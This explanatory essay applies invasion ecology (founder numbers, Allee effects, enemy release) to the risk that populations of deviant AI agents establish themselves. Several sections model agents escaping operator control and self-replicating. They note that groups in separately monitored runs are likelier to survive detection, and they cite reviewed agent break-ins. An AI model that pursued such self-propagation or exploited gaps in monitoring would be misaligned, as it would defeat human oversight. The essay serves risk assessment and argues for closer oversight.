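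The reply makes a convincing case that the number of founders affects success, but the bird records suggest that the effect is much weaker outside experiments. In the reply's own figures, a tenfold increase in founders multiplies the odds of success by 11 in the experiments but by about 1.4 in the bird records, or 2.6 after allowing for the kind of bird and the location.

The records also don't fit the formula if every founder has the same q. Of 67 introductions of just two birds, 18 succeeded (27 per cent). A constant q would therefore be about 0.85, and about 79 per cent of introductions of ten birds should succeed, but only four of 17 did. Part of the gap may come from unrecorded failures, since a pair of birds that vanished is easy to overlook. But q probably also varied widely between species and places. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) used population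 models to show that a major cause of failure was release into places where the birds had little chance whatever their number.

This matters when q is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that a place is hopeless, so that q is 1, and that otherwise q is 0.82. The average is 0.91, as in the first example, and a single founder still has a 9 per cent chance. But 50 founders now have a 50 per cent chance instead of 99 per cent, because extra founders don't help in a hopeless place. *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan 2016) makes the same point with introductions of dung beetles. The number of founders and the suitability of the place act together, so the effect of one can't be estimated without considering the other.

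### Rabbits in Australia

The history of rabbits in Australia helps separate the effect of the number of founders from the effect of how well they suit the place. Five domestic rabbits reached Sydney in 1788 with the first British settlers. Records list more than 90 further imports to the mainland before 1859, at least 30 per cent of them reported as releases into the wild. Some of these rabbits founded local populations, but none spread far.

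In October 1859 the family of Thomas Austin, a settler in Australia, sent him rabbits from Somerset in England so that he could hunt them. According to a relative's account, the family could catch only six wild rabbits, so they added seven that villagers had kept in hutches. The rabbits apparently bred on the 80-day voyage, because 24 arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years there were thousands on Austin's estate. Rabbits then spread at about 100 km a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal, and in 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. They remain a major pest, although Australians later released a virus against them.

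*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) supported historians' long-held suspicion that Austin's rabbits began the invasion, though a recent genetic study had argued for several origins. It compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread across thousands of kilometres. Genetic diversity in this group fell with distance from Barwon Park, as one would expect if the rabbits had spread a few at a time. The group's closest British relatives lived in the south-west of England, where Austin's family had caught their rabbits. DNA that passes only from mother to offspring suggested that all the mainland rabbits in the sample descended from about five imported females.

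The earlier failures are hard to explain by numbers alone. Austin's founding group of 24 was not large, with perhaps five females that left lasting lines, and people had already been releasing rabbits for 70 years. Alves and colleagues argue that ancestry made the difference. Reports of the earlier rabbits mention tameness, floppy ears and fancy coats, which are signs of domestic breeding and would be a handicap in the wild. Austin's rabbits were partly wild, and the DNA of the invasive group shows both wild and domestic ancestry.

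The main rival explanation is that settlers had made Australia more suitable for rabbits by clearing land for grazing, which provided food, and by killing many of their predators. If so, several of the existing local populations should have expanded, but the genetic evidence shows only one expansion. Rabbits in Tasmania and New Zealand also stayed local for decades, then multiplied in the 1860s after rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

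The evidence that one import began the invasion is much stronger than the evidence about why it succeeded. The study did not compare how well wild and domestic rabbits survive in the same Australian conditions. One rabbit, from Cattai near Sydney, had even more wild British ancestry than the invasive group, yet its population had not spread. Alves and colleagues suggest that its ancestors may have arrived after rabbits from Barwon Park had already filled the surrounding land, but they had only one animal as evidence. A changed landscape and better-suited rabbits may both have been necessary.

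The earlier releases also show how a long record of failure can mislead. Thirty per cent of 90 imports is 27 releases, and if none of 27 comparable releases leads to an invasion, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 10 per cent. An observer in 1858 could therefore reasonably have called the risk low. That estimate would have been sound for more domestic rabbits, but it had little bearing on wild ones. Each further release raises the risk because it gives the same kind of founder another chance and may also bring a kind more likely to spread.

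### Founders and releases of AI agents

For a deviant agent population, N is the size of the founding group. In the break-ins that Anthropic reviewed, each agent worked alone, so N would have been one even if the agent had tried to persist. An operator that runs several hundred agents on a shared task could introduce a larger founding group than most of the 832 bird introductions did.

The formula would overstate the chances of such a group, because its members' fates are linked. Copies of one model in one run share weaknesses, a budget and an operator who can stop them all together. A run is therefore more like a release at a single site with a high chance of disaster. Suppose that operators notice and end nine deviant groups in ten, and that in the others additions exceed losses by 10 per cent. One run with 100 deviant agents then has about a 10 per cent chance of establishing a population.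 Twenty runs with five deviant agents each, the same total, have about a 54 per cent chance that at least one does, provided that operators catch or miss each group independently. If a single monitoring system catches either all twenty groups or none, the chance is again about 10 per cent. Someone estimating the risk from a model should therefore count the separate runs, and the different operators and monitoring systems that oversee them, before counting the agents in each run.

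A group's chance of surviving also depends on how it adds members. A group of agents that grew mainly through rare finds, such as access to a machine with room for many new agents, would resemble the population in which one member in ten leaves 11 offspring. It would be more likely to die out than you would expect from its average growth. Because agents' runs are so short, the risky early period could be over within days.

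A new model is a new kind of founder, as Austin's wild rabbits were. Suppose that 200 deviant groups running on one model have all died out. If they were independent, the chance that the next group on that model survives under the same conditions is probably below 1.5 per cent. How far this limit applies to the model's successor depends on why the groups failed. If they died because they lost the operator's computing power when the run ended, the record is still informative about a successor that is no better at obtaining computing power elsewhere. If they died because the agents made mistakes or lost track of what they were doing, the record is weak evidence about a model trained to work reliably for longer. A change in the agents' surroundings, such as wider access to outside systems, can make the old record equally unreliable, as the settlers' clearing of land may have done for rabbits.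 Recording the model, conditions and cause of each failure is therefore worthwhile, as is restarting the count when a new model or setting removes that cause.

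## Checking whether there is a critical population size

The formula for a founding group leaves out the Allee effect, in which individuals survive or breed less well when there are few of them. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague found that goldfish in water containing harmful silver particles lived longer in a group than alone.

With a weak Allee effect, a small group grows more slowly per head than a large one, but it still grows. With a strong one, a group below a critical population size shrinks. Suppose a population of 100 grows by 20 per cent a year. A group of ten might grow by 5 per cent under a weak effect, or shrink by 20 per cent under a strong one, with the rate of decline rising as the group gets smaller.

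The difference affects what we can infer when a small group dies out. If the effect was weak, the group was unlucky, and another of the same size could well succeed. If it was strong, the group was likely to fail from the start, and even a long run of such failures is little evidence that a group above the critical size would fail too.

### Why small groups do worse

*The Evidence for Allee Effects* (2009) reviewed 91 studies of natural animal populations. *Mazes to Study the Effects of Spatial Complexity, Predation and Population Density* lists trouble finding mates, weaker shared defence and less cooperation in feeding among the most common causes of Allee effects. African wild dogs, for example, hunt in packs, and a small pack catches less. The larvae of one pine sawfly species bring up resin together when disturbed, which probably protects them better in larger groups.

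Another example is the European spruce bark beetle, which attacks in large numbers to overwhelm a tree's defences. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009), in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions*, point out that US port inspectors intercepted this beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it had not established in North America. They think the need for a mass attack is probably part of the reason. This argument assumes that other beetles got past the inspectors, since the intercepted ones never had a chance to establish.

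Trouble finding mates can produce a critical size by itself. If males search independently, the chance that at least one of n males finds a given female is

1 − e^(−λn),

where λ measures how easily one male finds one female. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* uses a formula of this kind for the spongy moth. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that a mated female leaves two daughters that survive to breed. The population then holds steady if half the females mate, which takes about seven males. With five males only 39 per cent of females mate and the population shrinks, while with 20 males 86 per cent mate and it grows quickly.

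Such a disadvantage does not always make the whole population shrink, because individuals in a sparse population also have less competition for food. Living in groups does not guarantee an Allee effect either. Angulo, Luque and colleagues (2018), in *Allee effects in social species*, note that ecologists widely assume social species are more prone to it, but that robust evidence that they are is rare. Field evidence is scarce in general because members of a sparse population are hard to find, let alone measure.

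### The spongy moth in North America

The best-studied invader with a critical population size is the spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars eat the leaves of more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub. In 1869 Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French lithographer, brought some egg masses to Medford, Massachusetts, and reared the caterpillars under netting until a storm tore the netting. He hunted for the escaped insects but missed some. According to *Spongy moths from Europe and Asia*, the moth has now reached 20 US states and five Canadian provinces and has stripped the leaves from more than 98 million acres of forest since 1924.

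Females of the North American population cannot fly and attract males with a scent. Adults live only a few days, and males tend to emerge first, so some have wandered out of range by the time the females are ready. In the 1990s researchers tethered unmated females to trees in places with different numbers of males and checked them after 24 hours. Few had mated where males were scarce, but nearly all had where males were plentiful. Spraying forests with flakes of artificial scent confuses the males and has eradicated sparse colonies without killing any moths.

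Other explanations have less support. North American moths descend from a few egg masses and have very little genetic variation, yet they multiply fast, so inbreeding is unlikely to hold small colonies back. Mice that eat the pupae may add to the effect, but Tobin and colleagues consider the evidence unclear.

People often carry the moth far beyond its range, for instance on cars and household goods. Between 1974 and 1996, traps in Washington State, on the opposite coast, detected 192 possible colonies. Of these, 162 died out without treatment, 123 of them within a year. The table gives the share of colonies that Tobin and colleagues report as failing there and in three regions at the edge of the moth's established range.

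| Male moths per trap at first | Washington State | Wisconsin | Illinois, Indiana, Ohio | West Virginia, Virginia, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 21% | 49% | 36% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 11% | 28% | 23% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 17% |

A falling failure rate does not prove that there is a critical size, because larger groups would fail less often even if only luck mattered. But luck alone would produce a more gradual decline than the one in Washington State. If 80 per cent of colonies with two trapped moths fail, the founding-group formula predicts that about 46 per cent of those with seven will fail (0.8 raised to the power 3.5), but none did. The comparison is rough, because only 30 of the 192 colonies did not die out by themselves, so the larger size classes must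 be small.

The other three regions have no sharp drop. One likely reason is that they border the established range, so newly arrived moths can add to a struggling colony. A colony in Washington State had to survive without new arrivals.

A more direct test is to measure growth at each density. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, used the grid of scented traps that the US government sets out along the moth's advancing edge. They compared about 65,000 pairs of counts, each pair from the same small area in two successive years, and calculated how often the number of moths held steady or rose at each density. They defined the critical density as the one at which this happened half the time. It was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. In Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, the number of moths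 held steady or rose less than half the time at every density, so they found no critical density.

The critical density also changed from year to year, and in Wisconsin it sometimes disappeared. In all three regions, the moth spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. Theorists had predicted this, and Caz Taylor and Alan Hastings covered it in their 2005 review of Allee effects in invasions, but there had been hardly any field evidence. The cause of the variation is less certain. The 2007 study found no explanation, since females seemed to depend on male numbers in much the same way everywhere, but later work attributes it to differences in how far males disperse.

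The advance also comes in pulses, about every four years. Small colonies ahead of the front die out until the populations behind it have grown large enough to send out colonies above the critical size. *The spread of non‐native species* adds that Allee effects can restrain invasions that would otherwise accelerate through rare long-distance jumps, because the organisms that make these jumps usually arrive in small numbers.

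*Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) analysed trap records from 1996 to 2008 and found that a colony needs enough ground as well as enough moths. Moths in the middle of a patch breed, while those that drift out find no mates, so a small patch loses moths at its edges faster than the middle replaces them. In most places where traps caught moths, the critical area was between 1 and 100 square kilometres. In the mathematical model in *Success rate of a biological invasion*, a scattered founding group likewise has to be larger than a compact one. Anyone applying a critical size should therefore count only the individuals that can reach each other, which may be far fewer than the total.

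### Whether agents could have a critical size

Agents don't need mates, so an agent that can add members by itself is more like a plant that fertilises its own flowers. Tobin and colleagues suggest that organisms that reproduce asexually may be considerably more invasive because they don't need mates either. The bark beetle is a closer comparison if adding a member is too hard for one agent but easier for many working together.

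Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model both cases. They call their model a toy theory, meant to provide a common framework rather than precise predictions. They count a controller and its helper agents as one member if these act as a single system, so there may be many more running processes than members.

In the first case every member works alone. Time is divided into intervals of average length τ, the time one attempt to add members takes. The other quantities are

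- N, the number of members;
- s, the chance that one member's attempt succeeds (Crawley and Tanaka write it as q);
- κ, the average number of members that a success adds;
- μ, the fraction of members lost in each interval.

The expected additions in an interval are κsN and the expected losses are μN, so the expected change is

N(κs − μ).

The population grows if s is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if s is smaller, whatever the value of N, so there is no critical size. For example, if a success adds one member on average and the group loses a fifth of its members per interval, the group grows only if each member's success rate is above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, a group of five and a group of 5,000 both shrink by about 10 per cent per interval. The founding-group formula applies as long as the members' fates are independent.

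In the second case all N members work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ members for every existing one, or κN in all. The expected change is now

N[κp(N) − μ].

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. The condition has the same form as in the first case, except that p(N) rises with N, so a small group can have a success rate below p_crit while a larger group of identical agents has one above it.

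### How success rises with numbers

To find a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching set of choices. They assume that each further step multiplies the number of possible paths by B, so searching all paths one step deeper takes about B times as much work. They also assume that searching slightly deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, at a rate ρ per step. Finally, they assume that the group's useful work is proportional to N, which means that members split up the search and pool what they find.

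Together these assumptions give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is its success rate. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, equals ρ divided by the natural logarithm of B. It measures how much the chance of failure falls as the group grows. For example, if B is 10 and ρ is 0.08, β is about 0.035, and a group ten times as large fails about 8 per cent less often.

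The critical population size is the N at which p(N) equals p_crit:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β).

The formula applies only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise p_crit is 1 or more, and the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time (p_ref = 0.10). Growth requires 20 per cent (p_crit = 0.20), and β is 0.035. The critical size is therefore 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its current value, so going from 90 to 80 per cent takes nearly five doublings.

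The next table follows the same example to other sizes, assuming that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Members | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A laboratory that tested only the group of 16 would see the population decline steeply, but would be wrong to conclude that a thousand copies of the same agent would also decline.

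The figure of 463 is very sensitive to its inputs, however, because 1/β is a large exponent. If β doubles to 0.07, the critical size falls to about 86. If p_crit rises to 0.25 because losses are a quarter higher, the critical size rises to about 2,900. If the 10 per cent came from ten successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent, which would put the critical size between about 40 and 1,900 even if β were known exactly.

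A more capable model also lowers the critical size. In the example, one agent working alone would succeed about 0.8 per cent of the time. If a new model raised that to 5 per cent and nothing else changed, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 136. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend estimating it again for each generation of models.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

The assumption that a success adds members in proportion to the existing number is as important as collaboration itself. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared obstacle that, once passed, lets every member add others at the same time. But a success might instead make room for a fixed number of newcomers, whatever the size of the group. If it always added 100 members in the example, the group of 16 would expect to gain ten and lose about three per interval, so it would grow until it had about 73 members,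 when expected losses would equal expected gains. The group would then have a ceiling instead of a critical size. An observer who knows what limits additions can tell which case is more likely.

The model also assumes that a member is no more likely to be lost in a large group than in a small one. This is doubtful, because many agents use more computing power and leave more traces than a few. In the example, each doubling of the group adds about two percentage points to the chance of success. If κ is 1 and each doubling beyond 16 members also raises the loss rate by two points, the group never reaches its critical size. A rise of one point per doubling would move the critical size from 463 to about 30,000. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with N as a natural extension of the model. The loss rate could also fall as the group grows if members protect each other, as sawfly larvae do.

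Scarcity matters for a similar reason. The model holds κ constant, so a population above the threshold grows forever, which no real population can do. Spongy moths stop increasing at about 283 per trap in Wisconsin and 673 in the southern region. If computing power or recruitable agents became scarce enough to halve κ, p_crit in the example would double to 0.40 and the critical size would rise to about 1.7 million. If scarcity set in early, the group might not be able to grow at any size, much as the moths in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio had no density at which they usually maintained their numbers.

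Crawley and Tanaka tested their assumption that work grows in proportion to numbers. If it grows more slowly, as N to the power 0.72, the critical size in their example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If shared communication becomes a bottleneck and useful work levels off, with an illustrative scale of 1,500 members, the critical size is about 550. If extra members unavoidably get in each other's way, with the same scale, the group grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. This range disappears if β falls from 0.035 to 0.033. A group that could leave surplus members idle or split into separate teams would avoid this congestion.

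The model follows averages and leaves out chance, including the chance extinctions that end many small populations. This is a serious omission when everyone depends on one joint attempt that either succeeds or fails completely. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. A group of 1,000 has a 22 per cent chance of success, so its average change is a gain of 2 per cent per interval, but its geometric mean change is a loss of about 4 per cent. A typical group would grow only above about 7,800 members. With smaller gains and losses, say κ at 0.1 and μ at 0.02, that threshold would be only about 600.

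Chance can also help a group below the critical size. Under the first set of numbers, a group of 300 has a 19 per cent chance of succeeding on its next attempt, which would take it to 540. The critical size is therefore the point where the odds change, and it is not safe to ignore a group slightly below it.

### The evidence about collaboration

How much agents gain from working together is the least certain part of the model. Crawley and Tanaka cite one study in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This result fits their formula, but reproducing software is a different task from adding members to a population. They also cite evidence that coordination overhead can limit or cancel the benefits of collaboration.

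Cybersecurity is closer to the task in question, but the published results for it cover groups of at most 16 agents. OpenAI reported how groups of one, four and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on two tests, each at five levels of reasoning effort. In one test, the agents had to produce a working attack on a known software flaw. In the other, they had to find information that is hard to find on the web. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately to the results from the three group sizes for each test and effort level. It ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on the security test and from 0.113 to 0.328 on the web search test.

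With the other numbers in the example unchanged, these ranges would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800 using the security results, and between about 23 and 45 using the search results. Neither test measures whether a group can add members, and OpenAI did not report how many attempts each success rate was based on. Many other curves would also fit the three points, including some with no threshold. Going from 16 agents to 463 extrapolates the curve to a group 29 times larger than any in the data.

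OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the tested group size. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any present population is near a threshold. They say that finding out whether current agents have one, and where it lies, will require measurements on larger groups. They want laboratories to make these measurements in controlled settings before running populations of untested size.

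## Testing whether the loss of enemies explains the growth

Crawley and Tanaka's model takes the loss rate μ as given. Enemy release, in which an introduced species leaves its enemies behind, is a well-known explanation of why that rate may be low. Whether this explanation is right affects the forecast. If it is, the population's growth should slow when those enemies arrive or something else takes their place. If the population is growing for another reason, their arrival may make little difference.

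### What the hypothesis requires

Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley gave the enemy release hypothesis its standard form in a 2002 review of plant invasions. (Michael Crawley is an ecologist, not the Erin Crawley who co-wrote *Ecology of AI Agents*.) They proposed that a plant arriving in a new region suffers less from plant-eaters and other natural enemies, and that it therefore multiplies and spreads quickly. Ecologists have since applied the idea to animals as well. Three things have to be true:

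- Natural enemies limited the species' numbers at home.
- Those enemies are missing or weaker in the new place, and local enemies do not make up for them.
- The population grows faster because of this.

Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Description*, reviewed earlier definitions and proposed a shorter one: "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." This version is easier to satisfy because "contributes" allows for other causes. It is also less useful for prediction, because it fits both a small contribution and a decisive one.

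The argument relies mainly on specialists, which are enemies that live off one species or a few close relatives. Generalists have a wider diet, so an introduced species will probably meet some wherever it lands. White campion, a European wildflower that has spread in North America, seems to have escaped its specialists. In Europe, a seed-eating insect and a fungus that infects the flowers badly damage it, but both are absent or very rare in North America. Overall, the plants are 17 times more likely to be damaged in Europe than in North America.

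*Enemy escape* (2017) distinguishes the general claim that enemy release explains the high densities of invasive species from the claim that it explains the density of one species. The general claim requires only that the hypothesis's conditions hold frequently, but to explain one species' density, all of them must hold for that species. Evidence that the hypothesis is often right is therefore only a starting point for judging a particular population.

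*Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* (Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways that losing enemies can help a species. In regulatory release, enemies were killing or weakening many individuals, so the population benefits as soon as they are gone. In compensatory release, the species was already well defended and lost little to its enemies, but its defences used a lot of resources. A plant that no longer needs toxins in its leaves, for example, can put more into growth and seeds. This benefit may take generations to appear, because natural selection has to favour individuals that put less into defence. If a well-defended species used few resources on defence, losing its enemies may bring no noticeable benefit.

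### How many enemies introduced species lose

Two papers from 2003 did much to popularize the hypothesis. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 plant species in their native and introduced ranges, and Mark Torchin and colleagues compared the parasites of 26 animal species. Both teams found fewer kinds of enemies in the introduced ranges.

*How strong is enemy release?*, a preprint by Zeng, Schembri and colleagues that has not yet been peer reviewed, is the largest compilation so far, with 691 measurements on plants, animals and algae. In 311 of these, researchers compared a species' introduced range with its home range, and the species experienced on average only 30 per cent as much enemy pressure in the introduced range. The other 380 measurements compared introduced species with native relatives, and the introduced species experienced on average 57 per cent of the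 pressure on the natives. Results varied widely, and in 36 per cent of the comparisons the introduced population was under more pressure than the population it was compared with.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the result depended on what researchers had measured. The difference was consistently large for the number of kinds of enemy, smaller for the damage they did, and not statistically significant for the host's fitness, meaning how well it survives and reproduces. The hypothesis is meant to explain population growth, but the evidence for it is weakest on fitness, the measure closest to growth.

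Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, collected their own data on damage instead of relying on published records. They studied 16 plant species that are native to Europe and widespread in south-eastern Australia, at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia, and made 11,600 visual estimates of how much of a leaf was missing or damaged. The plants had about 6.5 times as much leaf damage in Europe as in Australia, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 times. All 16 species had more damage in Europe, although the difference was statistically significant in only half of them. One person made all the estimates, which avoids differences between observers, and her estimates were within 1 per cent of digital measurements when checked. They did not measure whether the less damaged plants left more offspring.

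### Why missing enemies are not enough

We can expect almost every introduced species, harmless or invasive, to lose some enemies, because a small founding group carries only a few of the parasites and diseases found in its native range. Suppose that 100 introduced species have all left most of their enemies behind and that ten of them become invasive. Knowing that one of these species has few enemies doesn't change its chance of becoming invasive, which is still one in ten. In 2004, Colautti and colleagues found no study that had tested for enemy release in harmless introduced species. The Australian comparison has the same problem, because all 16 species had less damage there but a national list of weeds classes only six as invasive.

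Counts can also exaggerate the loss. Researchers often compare the enemies in the introduced range with those in the whole native range, although the founders came from only one part of it. If a fish has 60 kinds of parasite across its native range, 20 in the river that supplied the founders and 15 in its new home, it seems to have lost 75 per cent of its parasites, but it has lost only 25 per cent compared with the source river. Researchers may also have studied parasites less in the introduced range. Torchin and colleagues sampled 26 studies of parasites in rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, all widespread invaders, and only five dealt with the introduced range.

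The result also depends on what is compared. Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 tests of the hypothesis. Twelve compared a species in its native and introduced ranges, and 11 of these gave at least partial support. The other 13 compared introduced species with native ones in the same place. The introduced species suffered less from enemies in four of these, more in four, and about the same in five, where there was no clear difference. A species can therefore have far fewer enemies than it had in its native range and still have no advantage over the native species around it.

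Losing an enemy makes little difference if that enemy was not limiting the population. Suppose a population holds steady at home, where enemies kill 20 per cent of its members each year. In the new place, the share killed falls by 70 per cent, to 6 per cent. The share that survives enemies rises from 80 to 94 per cent, so if nothing else changes, the population grows by 17.5 per cent a year (0.94/0.80 = 1.175). If enemies killed only 2 per cent of members at home, the same proportional fall would produce growth of just 1.4 per cent a year. A count of missing enemies would be the same in both cases.

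Enemies may kill many of a species' offspring without limiting its population. Suppose a plant drops 1,000 seeds on ground with room for five seedlings. If insects eat 900 of the seeds, the remaining 100 can still fill all five places. Removing the insects would add no plants unless the extra seeds could reach bare ground nearby.

Enemies at home tend to have strong effects on marine organisms and freshwater plants but weak effects on land plants. Zeng and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. They found greater enemy release in molluscs and fish than in insects, but little in algae. Most experiments comparing the effects of enemies at home and abroad have used land plants, the species least likely to benefit from losing enemies.

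### Removing the enemies

A better test is to remove the enemies in both ranges and measure how much each population gains. The table gives invented yearly growth factors for two plants, where 1.0 means the population holds steady and 2.0 means it doubles.

| Conditions | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Home, with its enemies | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Home, after researchers remove the enemies | 2.4 | 1.1 |
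| New place, left alone | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New place, after researchers remove any enemies | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Both plants' populations are stable at home and more than double each year in the new place, and both may have lost the same number of enemies. But removing the enemies at home makes plant A grow about as fast as it does abroad, so enemy release can account for its growth there. Removing them hardly helps plant B, so something else about the new place must explain its growth.

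Of the 12 tests in Colautti and colleagues' review that compared a species at home and abroad, only four removed enemies to measure the effect on the host. In one, fungicide and pesticide affected a tropical shrub in the forest shade but not in open ground. In another, European beachgrass had fewer harmful soil worms in its introduced range, but sterilising the soil did not improve its germination, survival or growth. The other two supported the enemy-loss explanation without conditions, because plants gained more from the removal of soil organisms in soil from their home range than in soil from the introduced range. However, this treatment also kills microbes that help plants, so the plants may have found more helpful microbes abroad rather than lost enemies.

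Few researchers have measured how the loss of enemies affects the growth of populations rather than of single plants. *Enemy escape* reports one experiment that did, on the nodding thistle, a European plant that has invaded the Americas and Oceania. Removing the insects that eat its seeds at home increased its population growth more than 2.5-fold. This is good evidence that enemies limited the thistle at home, but showing that their absence explains its growth abroad would also require evidence that seed-eaters take much less of its seed there.

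*Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* describes a design much closer to the one in the table. The researchers excluded insects and harmful soil organisms from two plants in both Europe and the United States. Tansy is native to Europe and invasive in the United States, while Canada goldenrod is native to the United States and invasive in Europe, so a general difference between the continents could not favour both invaders. The results varied with the type of enemy, the plant and the presence of competitors, so a single experiment with one enemy and one plant may be a poor guide to other cases.

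Dawson, Bottini and colleagues tested whether enemy release distinguishes invasive species from others. In a garden in Switzerland, they grew seven invasive species, eight introduced species that had not become invasive, and 14 native species, with and without pesticide and at two nutrient levels. If the invasive species succeeded because insects left them alone, they should have gained less from the pesticide than the natives, which still had their enemies. Plants grew more with pesticide, so insects were harming them, but the three groups gained about the same at both nutrient levels.

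This result counts against enemy release as a general explanation for why some introduced plants become invasive and others do not. It has less bearing on whether a given species does better abroad than at home, because the experiment took place in only one of the two ranges. It also covered insects and other small plant-eaters but not diseases, and it measured plant weight rather than population growth. Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, reached a similar conclusion from three years of data on 61 plant species, finding that the amount of release changed over time and was not associated with invasiveness.

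### Other explanations for fast growth

Disturbance is one alternative explanation for the growth. A fire, a flood or a plough can remove the resident plants and leave light, water and nutrients unused. A newcomer that arrives then can multiply quickly even if its enemies came with it. Spare resources can also appear without disturbance, for example when fertiliser washes off a field. Plants of rich soils often put less into defending their leaves, so one plant may benefit from both spare nutrients and missing enemies.

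These causes are hard to separate in the case of the Australian rabbits, because settlers both cleared land and killed predators. Killing predators is also a form of enemy release, although the rabbits did not escape those predators by moving. *Enemy escape* treats it as a separate case because people can undo it by letting the predators recover. If Thomas Austin's rabbits succeeded because of their wild ancestry, neither change may have been decisive.

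A newcomer may also benefit from enemies it shares with the native species if it tolerates them better, because they then weaken its competitors more. Colautti and colleagues call this the "enemy of my enemy" hypothesis. Allen (2021) describes an experiment with 160 plant communities that fits it. The introduced plants dominated even though they accumulated more plant-eating insects than the natives and shared more of them with other species. In such a case, adding a generalist enemy could make the invasion worse.

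The next table lists evidence that would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Possible cause of the growth | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Missing enemies | Removing enemies at home speeds up growth a lot; removing those in the new place has little effect |
| Disturbance or spare resources | Growth slows once residents recover or the resources run out, although the enemies are still missing |
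| Repeated arrivals | Numbers fall when the arrivals stop |
| Better-suited founders | Founders from another source do worse in the same place |
| Shared enemies that harm residents more | Removing the shared enemies helps residents more than the newcomer |

Several rows may apply at once, since none of these causes excludes the others. Fast growth alone does not show which causes are present, because all five can produce it.

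### How enemies catch up

Enemy release may not last. Local insects and diseases can start to attack a newcomer, its old enemies can arrive later, and some enemies may evolve to exploit it better. *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time* (Schulte, Wahl and Staude, 2025) studied how long this takes for non-native plants in Europe. It used a database of 127,032 records of which small plant-feeders live on which plants. The plant-feeders include leaf-mining insects, mites, gall-forming insects and fungi, but not free-feeding caterpillars.

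Native woody plants had about 6.2 species of these plant-feeders on average, while introduced ones had 2.2. For other plants the averages were 4.1 and 1.8. The numbers on introduced plants rose with time since introduction and, even more strongly, with how widely the plant had spread. In the paper's model, an introduced woody plant takes about 180 years to gain as many plant-feeders as the average native, and other introduced plants take about 306 years. Having close relatives in the native flora made no significant difference, which is surprising if shared traits make it easy for local insects to switch to a new plant.

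However, the plant-feeders on widespread introduced plants fed on about 29 or 30 plant species on average, roughly twice as many as the plant-feeders on native plants. So generalists had moved in, but specialists mostly had not. Schulte and colleagues recorded how many species used a plant, but iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where some of the work took place, points out that they did not examine how badly the plants suffered. Black locust, a North American tree that reached Europe more than 300 years ago, now has over 100 kinds of small plant-feeder, but we cannot tell from that number alone whether they slow its spread.

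The most widespread introduced plants in the study had more enemies than less widespread ones, which seems to contradict enemy release, but Schulte and colleagues say that their data can't test the hypothesis directly. A plant can be widespread without being invasive. It may also have spread while it had few enemies and picked them up afterwards, so a survey done long after an invasion can miss the release that started it.

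Evidence on how quickly enemies catch up with introduced species is mixed. Xirocostas and colleagues found no relationship between leaf damage and time since introduction, but 16 species are too few to rule one out. They cite an earlier analysis in which plants introduced less than 50 years ago had more enemy release than those introduced 50 to 200 years ago, which were damaged about as much as at home. In a faster case, an invasive seaweed in the Mediterranean at first benefited from a lack of grazers, but within a decade the main plant-eating fish was eating large amounts of it.

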